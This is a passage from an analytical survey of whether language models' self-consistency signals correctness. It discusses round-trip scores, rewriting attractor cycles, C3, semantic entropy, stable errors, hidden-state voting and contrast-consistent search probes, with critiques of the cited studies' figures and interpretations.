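- **A limited vocabulary.** A model that answers with only k different numbers has an error of at least about 25/k. With five numbers, for instance, the best it can do is divide the scale into bands of 20 and answer with the middle of the right band, which gives an average error of 5.

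The table shows seven of the 19 models:

| Model | Different numbers (k) | Minimum error (25/k) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

GPT-5.4 nano, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B did no better than always answering 50. With only 30 random numbers, that constant guess could easily have an error anywhere from 20 to 30, so Gemma 4 8B may not have beaten it either. The best models' errors are far enough below 25 that this uncertainty doesn't matter for them.

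A model can do worse than a constant guess even though its answers depend on the input. Suppose it recovers the number perfectly half of the time and reverses the scale the other half, turning 20 into 80. The reversed answers have an average error of 50, so the overall error is 25. If its answers were equally spread out but unrelated to the input, the error would be 33. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale when the researchers asked it to explain its answers, which may partly explain its high error.

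Petridis and colleagues distinguish this kind of self-consistency from calibration, by which they mean using words as people do. A model that describes 70 as "unlikely" and reads "unlikely" as 70 has no round-trip error, but it would mislead its readers. A less extreme case is "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average, compared with 37 for people.

### Perfect scores for wrong conversions

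Three invented examples show how a round-trip score can differ from the correctness of the conversion:

| Task | Converted text | Converted back | Round-trip score | Conversion correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "The train is late" into French | The train is late | The train is late | Perfect | No |
| Convert $110 into euros at $1.10 per euro | €88 | $110 | Perfect | No |
| Summarize "The bridge closed on May 3 after an inspector found cracks" | Cracks closed the bridge | The bridge closed because of cracks | Low | Yes |

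In the first example, the model copies its input both times. To check how often models skip the edit like this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified the instruction as at least partly carried out in 93.8% of them, so plain copying can't explain most of the high scores. But it classified 16.7% of the steps as only partial edits, which are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

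In the currency example, the model uses a rate of $1.25 per euro in both directions, and the two errors cancel. Laban and colleagues consider such cancellation improbable because models make errors at random. That is a good argument against accidental cancellation, but a model that has the wrong exchange rate, or the wrong meaning for a technical term, may make the same mistake in both directions. Many round-trip tests, including the translation benchmark *M-GATE*, use one model for both steps. Using a different model to convert back would make shared mistakes less likely, but that model could repair a bad conversion by guessing the original.

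The summary is correct but leaves out the date and the inspector, which no model could restore from the summary alone. DELEGATE-52 therefore uses only reversible edits. Some edits become reversible with an extra file. For example, a model that rearranges the sections of a report can record their original order in that file.

If a conversion has only one right result and an exact inverse, two correct steps always recover the original. A failed round trip then means that at least one step went wrong, but it doesn't show which. The share of perfect round trips is therefore an upper limit on how often both steps were correct, just as mode agreement is an upper limit on accuracy. It doesn't set a lower limit, because every perfect round trip could result from copying or from two errors that cancel out.

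### Fixed points and loops

If P(T) is a model's rewrite of a text T under a fixed instruction, repeated rewriting produces the sequence

Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ)

A text T is a fixed point if the model's rewrite of it, P(T), is identical to T. In a two-step loop, the model rewrites text A as B and B as A. For example, it might keep alternating between "The shop opens at nine" and "The store opens at 9 a.m."

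With truly deterministic decoding and a length limit, every sequence of texts must end in a fixed point or a loop. There are only finitely many possible texts, so one must eventually recur, and because each text depends only on the one before it, everything after that repeats too. The loops could be too long for anyone to observe. Experiments can show how quickly they appear, how short they are, and whether they persist with some randomness.

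Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous version. The models soon began to alternate between two similar groups of wordings. When paraphrasing a sentence about the US Senate, for example, GPT-4o mini described the filibuster with the phrase "serves as a safeguard to prevent" in its seventh version, switched to "acts as a protection to stop" in the eighth, and returned to "safeguard" in the ninth.

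The researchers measured this with a periodicity score:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the edit distance between a text and the one two steps earlier, meaning the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length. A perfect two-step loop scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 or higher for the Qwen2.5 models, and GPT-4o scored 0.81.

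A fixed point also scores 1, because a text that never changes is the same as it was two steps earlier. Comparing all 15 versions with one another gives clearer evidence for loops, because the even-numbered versions resembled one another and so did the odd-numbered ones.

The loops continued even when the researchers raised the temperature, chose randomly among four prompts, or had four different models take turns. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each step lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62. When the model also received the previous version and had to write something different from both the current and previous versions, it produced a three-step loop.

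Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in other tasks, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it back and forth. Translation is bound to produce a two-step pattern because every second text is in the same language, so its score only measures how little each round trip changes the text.

The experiment with four models suggests that the models partly share preferences in wording. As they took turns rewriting, the new versions became more and more predictable to Llama 3 8B, including those that other models had written. Agreement between models on a final wording is therefore weak evidence that the wording is accurate, because the models may just share stylistic preferences.

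### Self-refinement of abstracts

A model told to paraphrase has to change the text every time, while a model told to edit can leave a good text alone. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each. They told the model to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping every claim, method, result and number.

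The researchers counted a text as an exact fixed point if a revision changed nothing, and as an approximate one if two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of the text by edit distance and changed the word count by less than 3%.

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with an exact fixed point | 100% | 94% |
| Average revisions before the exact fixed point | 2.6 | 4.7 |
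| Abstracts with an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Abstracts unchanged by the last revision | 92% | 56% |

The first and last rows show that, at temperature 0, every abstract reached a point where a revision changed nothing, but the last revision still changed four of them (8%). With deterministic decoding, an abstract that stays the same once should stay the same in every later revision. These four must have started changing again, which fits the evidence that commercial services are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Many more abstracts started changing again at the default temperature. One revision without changes is therefore not a reliable sign that a text has settled.

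The changes were small from the start. At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last one 0.03%. Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average change at the default temperature:

change at step t ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

The first part shrinks by about 60% with every revision, leaving a remainder of 0.7%. The curve fits very well (R² = 0.99), but a curve with three adjustable numbers can easily fit ten averages that fall smoothly, so the good fit doesn't explain why the slowdown happens.

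The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts to find out whether they had improved. It picked the final version every time and gave all versions full marks for technical accuracy. But Gemini may favor the same style as GPT-5.5, so this is weak evidence that human readers would agree. Ten abstracts are also too few to show that the revisions never change a claim.

### Loops between correct and incorrect programs

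Programs can be used to test whether repeated revision improves content, because a computer can run every version. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly check C++ solutions to 20 programming problems for bugs. The models saw only the current program, not its history or any test results. A program counted as correct if it passed all its hidden tests within the time limit.

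The repair rate is the chance that a revision turns an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance of the reverse. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at temperature 0:

| Type of revision | Program at the start | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fix at a time | Correct | 6.2 | 29.3 |
| One fix at a time | Incorrect | 2.3 | 26.1 |
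| Whole file | Correct | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Whole file | Incorrect | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The rates cover every step in a sequence, so even programs that start out correct have a repair rate, measured after the model breaks them. Damage was more likely than repair in three of the four cases. The exception was when the model rewrote the whole file of a program that started out incorrect.

Many sequences ended in loops, especially when the model fixed one bug at a time. Some loops contained only correct programs, some only incorrect ones, and some both. Suppose a program should go through a list of n items, starting from 0. The condition "i < n" is correct, while "i <= n" goes one item too far. If the model flags each version as a bug, it will keep replacing one with the other. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the user gets whichever version the last step happened to produce.

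Some programs reached a fixed point even though the model still judged them faulty. To make a fix, the model had to quote the code it was replacing. If the quoted code did not appear in the program, the edit failed and the program stayed the same. Under deterministic decoding, the model would then repeat the same failed edit every time.

Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model has often learned only one of the many correct ways to write a program. It can switch to that version when it can rewrite the whole file, but when it has to make one fix at a time, it may treat correct code as faulty because the code doesn't match that version. This hypothesis would explain why single fixes did so much damage to correct programs.

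### Preferred wording or settled content

Another result from the bug-fixing study shows that repeated rewriting can converge without fixing any bugs. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B that separated programs the model treated as buggy from those it treated as sound. When they steered the model away from "buggy", it stopped editing altogether, so every program, correct or not, immediately became a fixed point.

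A text can also stop changing after its meaning has changed, because convergence only requires each version to match the one before. If the first revision drops a qualification, for example, later revisions may all leave it out. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared revisions of the same essays by people and by language models. The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings further, and mostly in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. The researchers conclude that the models changed the essays' meaning, but embeddings also reflect style, so some of the shift may come from wording alone.

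A text may stop changing for several reasons, as with answer probabilities that level off over repeated answers. The model may treat the content as correct or favor the wording, or the prompt may forbid changes to the content. The prompt in the study of abstracts forbade such changes, so a model that follows it should improve the wording of a false claim without correcting it.

Researchers could separate style from content by having a model repeatedly rewrite two contradictory versions of a text. One version might report that a method raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, and the other that it lowered accuracy from 75% to 70%. If both versions settle into the same style but keep their original claims, the model has a stable preference for wording but no visible preference between the claims. If both end up with the same claim, the model also favors that claim, and checking whether it is true would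 require evidence from outside the model.

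## How well agreement predicts correctness

A model can consistently give the same wrong answer, but agreement between its answers is a useful sign of correctness if right answers are usually more stable than wrong ones. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers.

### Adding a neutral sentence

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested four scores in this way:

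- **Self-report.** The model states its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer.
- **Repetition.** The model answers the same prompt many times, and the score is how well the answers agree. Researchers often call this self-consistency.
- **Paraphrase agreement.** The model answers several wordings of the question, and the score is again how well the answers agree.
- **Cross-contextual consistency (C3).** The model answers with and without an irrelevant sentence in front of the question, and the score is high if its answers stay the same.

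C3 is the researchers' own method. It assumes that a well-founded answer should survive a change of context that has nothing to do with the question. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes sentences of 5 to 15 words that share the question's topic but neither support nor contradict any answer. In front of a question about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, it put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend."
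2. A program discards sentences that are too similar to earlier ones.
3. The tested model answers the original prompt 30 times and the prompts with an added sentence 30 times, at temperature 1.
4. A small model, Qwen3-8B, decides which answers are equivalent.
5. The researchers compute the distance between the two batches of answers, rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and subtract it from 1.

Suppose a model answers "22" in 28 of 30 trials on the original prompt. C3 is high if the model also answers "22" in 27 of 30 trials when the prompt has an added sentence, and low if it does so in only 12.

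The method works only if the added sentences are neutral. Wu and colleagues checked this on high school statistics questions and found that the sentences did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers in any of 26 models. Sentences that helped on some questions and hurt on others would also pass this check, because it is based on averages.

### Results on six benchmarks

The main comparison covers 16 models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. The table gives the average AUROC of each score:

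| Benchmark | Self-report | Repetition | Paraphrase agreement | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
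| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Models' self-reported confidence was close to chance at predicting correctness everywhere, because models often claim nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found a similar result when Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about tables. Asking the model to assess its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.57, while methods based on agreement gave about 0.74 to 0.75.

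How well agreement predicts correctness depends heavily on the questions. C3 separated right from wrong answers well on arithmetic but only slightly on statistics. One reason may be that the prompts for both asked for only the final answer, which probably hurts more on statistics questions that need several steps.

The averages also combine very different results for different models. On the statistics questions, C3 had an AUROC of 0.793 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.494 for the 8-billion-parameter one. On SimpleQA, C3 did better than repetition for ten of the 16 models and worse for five, including GPT-4.1 (0.742 compared with 0.762).

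Wu and colleagues report that C3 generally becomes more informative as models get larger. Among the Llama models, AUROC rises from 0.684 for the smallest to 0.791 for the largest on CommonsenseQA, but falls from 0.942 to 0.674 on SimpleQA. The smallest Llama model gets almost nothing right on SimpleQA, so its high AUROC there depends on a few correct answers.

### Is rewording worse than repetition?

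Paraphrase agreement did slightly worse than repetition on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest the model that writes the paraphrases sometimes changes the question's meaning.

The results for individual models raise doubts about the paraphrase figures. On SVAMP, paraphrase agreement has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than repetition agreement for all 16 models, and a calibration error exactly 0.015 higher. Separate measurements on such different models should vary more. On HumanEval, the gap differs between models, but each model's gap is the same to within 0.001 on all four published measures, which use different formulas. Without an explanation for these patterns, the figures are weak evidence that paraphrase agreement predicts correctness less well than repetition agreement does.

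Other comparisons suggest that varying the prompt and sampling repeatedly predict correctness about equally well. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that SPUQ, a method that alters the prompt, had a competitive AUROC but not the best. In the study of questions about tables, a method that varies the input scored 0.737, compared with 0.750 and 0.752 for two methods that sample repeatedly, but it needed fewer calls to the model.

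### What C3 adds to repetition

In theory, C3 ignores scattered answers if they scatter in the same way with and without the added sentence, while repetition penalizes them.

Two batches of 30 answers rarely split in exactly the same way. If the true split is 60–40, the share of the more common answer differs between batches by about 10 percentage points on average, by chance alone. A model that always gives the same answer has no such difference. C3 therefore falls when a model's answers are scattered, even if the added sentences have no effect.

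Two further results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. They replaced the distance between batches with the average agreement between answers from different batches, which directly penalizes scattered answers. On SimpleQA this gave an AUROC of 0.813, close to the original version's 0.823. They also replaced GPT-4.1's sentences with random web text and still got 0.801, slightly above the 0.792 for repetition.

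Wu and colleagues conclude that C3 is useful because it compares the two conditions, and that the exact distance formula matters little. One could test this by drawing both batches from the original prompt. If the score then predicted correctness just as well, the added sentences would be unnecessary.

C3 also had the lowest calibration error on all six benchmarks, but this comparison is less meaningful than the one using AUROC. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* warns that calibration errors are harder to compare across sampling methods because many agreement scores aren't probabilities.

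### Mastered, brittle, biased and unlearned questions

Wu and colleagues also used C3 to sort benchmark questions. They averaged accuracy and C3 over the 16 models for each question and divided the questions at the median of each:

| Group | Accuracy | C3 | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | High | High | The models know the answer |
| Brittle | High | Low | The models rely on surface patterns, perhaps from seeing the question in training |
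| Biased | Low | High | The models share a misconception |
| Unlearned | Low | Low | The models don't know the answer |

Many CommonsenseQA and HumanEval questions were mastered, while most SimpleQA questions were unlearned. Many statistics questions were also mastered, but a noticeable cluster were biased, which helps explain why C3 did poorly on the statistics questions.

The labels are easy to overinterpret. Because the split is at the median, half of all questions count as having low accuracy, however good the models are. Averaging over models also hides differences between them. If eight models always answer a question correctly and the other eight always give a wrong answer, the question has high C3 and 50% accuracy, so it could end up in the biased group.

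HumanEval had many brittle questions, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that high scores on it partly reflect memorization. But two correct programs can solve a problem in different ways. If Qwen3-8B classifies them as different answers, a model that always writes working code will still have a low C3.

### Semantic entropy

Wu and colleagues' approach builds on earlier methods that measure how much sampled answers vary. The best known is semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a test for what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that could easily change on another attempt.

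Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. Typically, a model trained to recognize when one sentence follows from another checks this for each pair of answers.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example with a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. A very small model, Qwen 0.5B, answered D, A, B, D and C in five attempts. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three options have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, out of a maximum of 2 for four options. The high entropy correctly indicates that D, the most frequent answer, is unreliable.

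The paper contrasts this with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which was 0.000 bits when it wrote D. The two figures can't describe the same conditions, because a model that is practically certain of D would not pick another letter in three of five attempts. The sampled answers probably came from a different prompt or a higher temperature. The example therefore illustrates the formula well, but it doesn't show a model that is certain of its words and uncertain of its answer.

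Semantic entropy works much less well when a model has learned something false. On TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a difference far too small to identify most of the wrong answers. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on answers labeled as correct or incorrect.

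When the 2024 study came out, Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method would not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic" in doing something bad.

### Stable errors

Repeated sampling reveals an error only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.99, ten samples will all be identical about 90% of the time, and more samples will mostly repeat the mistake.

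Papers use conflicting terms for such errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for questions that a model answers wrongly in every wording without expressing uncertainty, which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by it. If rewording the question produces a correct answer at least once, the paper calls the original error a "semantic illusion". Flouro and Chadwick reserve "hallucination" for unstable answers and call stable wrong ones incorrect. A paper that claims to detect hallucinations may therefore exclude stable errors by definition.

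Even the 2026 definition of confabulation doesn't quite match that of a stable error. A model that gives five different wrong answers to five wordings of a question meets the definition of confabulation, although its inconsistency would be an obvious warning.

Many errors are at least partly unstable. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) looked at the moment when a model commits to an answer, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of wrong outputs. At a probability of 0.2, ten samples would include the right answer at least once 89% of the time. Some of the remaining wrong outputs may also be unstable, since the probability may be spread over several wrong answers.

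*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) describes a clear case of stable answers that disagree with a reference. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity under two conditions. Using only the table, the models had to select genes by rules such as "false discovery rate of at most 5%". Each model did every task ten times.

Riasat compared the selected genes with those chosen by DESeq2, a standard statistics program. She measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 genes that share five have a Jaccard index of 5/35, or 0.14.

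| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference, strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with reference, relaxed threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with reference, 20 top borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement between runs, 20 top borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the borderline task, each of the three models repeated its own list every time, but only Gemini's was right, so repeatability alone could not distinguish it from the other two.

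Claude's results need a different explanation from GPT-5.2's. In a separate ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. This result, along with its zero agreement on every selection task, suggests that it may have failed to read the table properly rather than misapplied the statistics. That would still be a serious failure that the repeatability measure did not detect, but it would be little evidence about the model's reasoning. The study also uses only one dataset, so it shows that perfect repeatability can accompany zero agreement, but not how often this happens.

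Riasat also compared two similar prompts for ranking the borderline genes, one emphasizing statistical significance and the other effect size. Gemini's two lists had a Jaccard index of only 0.08, even though each prompt gave stable results on its own. Some of this difference may be justified, because the prompts can be read as requests for different rankings.

Flouro and Chadwick use a simpler example of a stable error, the compressed model that called the sun the largest planet, to argue that compression can make a model settle on wrong facts. But on their 50 factual prompts, average mode agreement fell from 0.440 to 0.232 after compression, so the compressed model was usually less stable on facts. Agreement rose slightly on math problems, from 0.296 to 0.316. The researchers' company has a patent pending on its compression research, which gives them an interest in showing that compression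 makes models more reliable.

### Do hidden states add anything?

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, tested whether comparing the hidden states behind matching answers helps to pick the right one. The usual way to combine several answers is a majority vote. They instead give each answer a score of

V(a) = λ × consistency(a) + (1 − λ) × share(a)

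Share(a) is the fraction of responses that give answer a. Consistency(a) is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of those responses, taken just before the model writes its final choice. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives an ordinary majority vote.

Suppose six of ten responses choose A, with an average similarity of 0.60, and four choose B, with an average similarity of 0.90. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.65, so the method chooses B even though A has more votes.

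The researchers tested four small models on multiple-choice questions, with 6 or 12 responses per question. The prompts reworded the request for reasoning but not the question. The researchers tried one version of the method with raw hidden states, one that first converts the hidden states into a small number of active features with a sparse autoencoder, and one that has a separate model compare the written responses instead of using hidden states.

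The table shows accuracy on questions where the responses disagreed:

| Model | Majority vote (%) | Compare texts | Compare raw hidden states | Compare sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.7 | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.6 | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3 | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

Using hidden states improved on the majority vote by 0.8 to 1.8 points, but comparing only the response texts already gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. Hidden states therefore added at most 0.8 points over text comparison. The table covers only questions on which responses disagreed, so the gain over all questions is smaller. If responses disagreed on half of the questions, a 1.8-point improvement on those would raise overall accuracy by 0.9 points.

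It is also unclear what the similarity measures. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 judge which of two groups of responses reasoned more coherently. It chose the group with more similar sparse features in 82 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It chose the group with more similar raw hidden states in only 45 to 73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Yet both ways of measuring similarity improved accuracy by about the same amount, so coherent reasoning doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

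Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a model is confidently and systematically wrong, because the model's hidden states may still be consistent. When every response gives the same wrong answer, the method can't help because there is no other answer to choose.

### Models that judge their own output

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether a model's checks agree with what it produced. The model creates something that is supposed to have a certain property, then judges whether it does. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct option, then answers the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line in a soccer stadium and later denied that the line had all of them.

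The tests covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers corrected the scores for chance agreement, as kappa statistics do. Models that answered benchmark questions about equally well could differ widely in how well their judgments matched their own output.

The researchers then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of them. At equal accuracy on medical exam questions, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this a consistency dilemma because consistency makes a model easier to use in automated systems but was also associated with more repeated mistakes.

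There are several reasons for caution:

- **Few models.** The analysis has 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the association exists only between the ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). The overall result has a p-value of 0.036, and such calculations are unreliable with only ten models.
- **One influential test.** The association became much weaker when the researchers left out a test in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.
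- **A tendency to say yes.** A model that approves almost everything will often approve its own output and so look consistent. The same tendency could lead it to accept unsafe medical advice. The researchers say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.
- **Selected mistakes.** The medical data is a collection of known errors, so it does not measure how often a model is wrong overall.

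The study shows that choosing the most consistent of several models is not a reliable way to find the most accurate one, but it does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

### Many answers from one source

Agreement is strong evidence when it comes from independent sources. Suppose three witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

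0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

If two of them just repeat what the other one said, their agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 70%.

Repeated answers from a language model are like repeated testimony from one witness, because the same weights, trained on the same text, determine the probabilities for every sample. If a misconception was common in that text, it can make the same wrong answer likely every time. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but not of whether that answer is correct.

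Rewording the question or adding a neutral sentence tests whether an answer depends on the exact prompt, while repeating the same prompt does not. These changes can reveal an accidental answer, but they add no new source of facts. Comparing hidden states has the same limit, because the hidden states and the answers come from the same weights.

In *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, Brilliant proposes that models struggle to correct their own reasoning because they have the same weaknesses when checking an answer as when writing it. A false belief that produced the answer will also make the answer look right. Repeated self-criticism could then make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

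A different model can provide more independent evidence. Stable errors often differ between models, and research from 2025 found that adding hidden states from a second model made these errors easier to detect. But models with similar training data may share misconceptions. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes. Agreement between two models is stronger evidence of correctness than agreement within one, but weaker than agreement between independent sources.

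### Base rates

How much to trust a stable answer also depends on how often the model is right, known as the base rate. Suppose 90% of a model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong answers are stable. For 1,000 questions, this gives:

| | Model with 70% accuracy | Model with 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 630 | 180 |
| Wrong and stable | 120 | 320 |
| Share of stable answers that are correct | 84% | 36% |
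| Correct and unstable | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong and unstable | 180 | 480 |
| Share of unstable answers that are correct | 28% | 4% |

Stability raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 84% on the easier questions and from 20% to 36% on the harder ones, where a stable answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

AUROC doesn't show this difference. It compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, so it ignores how many there are of each. If the score is either "stable" or "unstable", a correct answer ranks higher than a wrong one in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs and ties with it in 42%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75 at either level of accuracy.

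Wu and colleagues also found that C3 has a similar AUROC on HumanEval (0.847) and SimpleQA (0.823), but its highest-scoring answers are correct far less often on SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong. The share of highest-scoring answers that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs, was 0.943 on HumanEval and 0.389 on SimpleQA.

For the same reason, a cutoff that works on one set of questions may fail on another. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) set its entropy cutoffs using 100 questions whose answers models could know and 100 whose answers they could not, and warns that the cutoffs need to be set again for other uses. It also found that the relationship between entropy and correctness reversed when models were asked for citations. The share of stable answers that are wrong can also change, so knowing a model's new accuracy is not enough to correct the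 calculation. Someone has to check a sample of stable and unstable answers to the kind of questions the model will face.

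## Whether consistency alone can pick out the truth

Checking a sample of stable answers requires knowing the correct ones. For questions that nobody can answer yet, some researchers have tried to find the truth through consistency alone. They use no labels (correct answers supplied from outside) and instead search a model for whatever is most consistent, hoping that it is also true.

### Contrast-consistent search

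Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Like the supervised truth probes described earlier, CCS trains a linear probe on hidden states, but nobody tells it which statements are true. It works as follows:

1. Write each yes/no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
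2. Record the model's hidden state for each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from all the "Yes" ones, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to give each text a probability of being true, by making the following loss as small as possible:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

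| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency part | Confidence part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although its answer, that cats are not mammals, is false. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both ways of reading each probe and reported the more accurate one, so the reported accuracy could never fall below 50%.

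The argument for the method is that truth obeys rules of consistency that few other features of a language model are likely to obey, so a feature that obeys them is probably truth.

Their results seemed to support this. Across five early models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate. However, the model behaved similarly when the example answers were right, so the drop may have come more from the unusual prompt than from the false answers.

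Burns and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't use the consistency rule. They took the difference between the two hidden states of each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most. This method was right 70.1% of the time, so most of CCS's success may come from comparing pairs of texts rather than from the loss that rewards consistency.

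### Other features that satisfy the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rule does not single out truth. (Sebastian Farquhar also co-wrote the later study of semantic entropy.) Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

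consistency part = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence part = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answers say only whether the number of words is even.

A second proof covers less certain probes. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 on any set of questions produces a probe that gives the opposite answers to those questions. For instance, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The loss stays the same if its confidence part treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original formula does not quite do. With that correction, both pairs have a loss of 0.02. So for any probe that finds the truth, every other set of answers also has a probe with the same loss.

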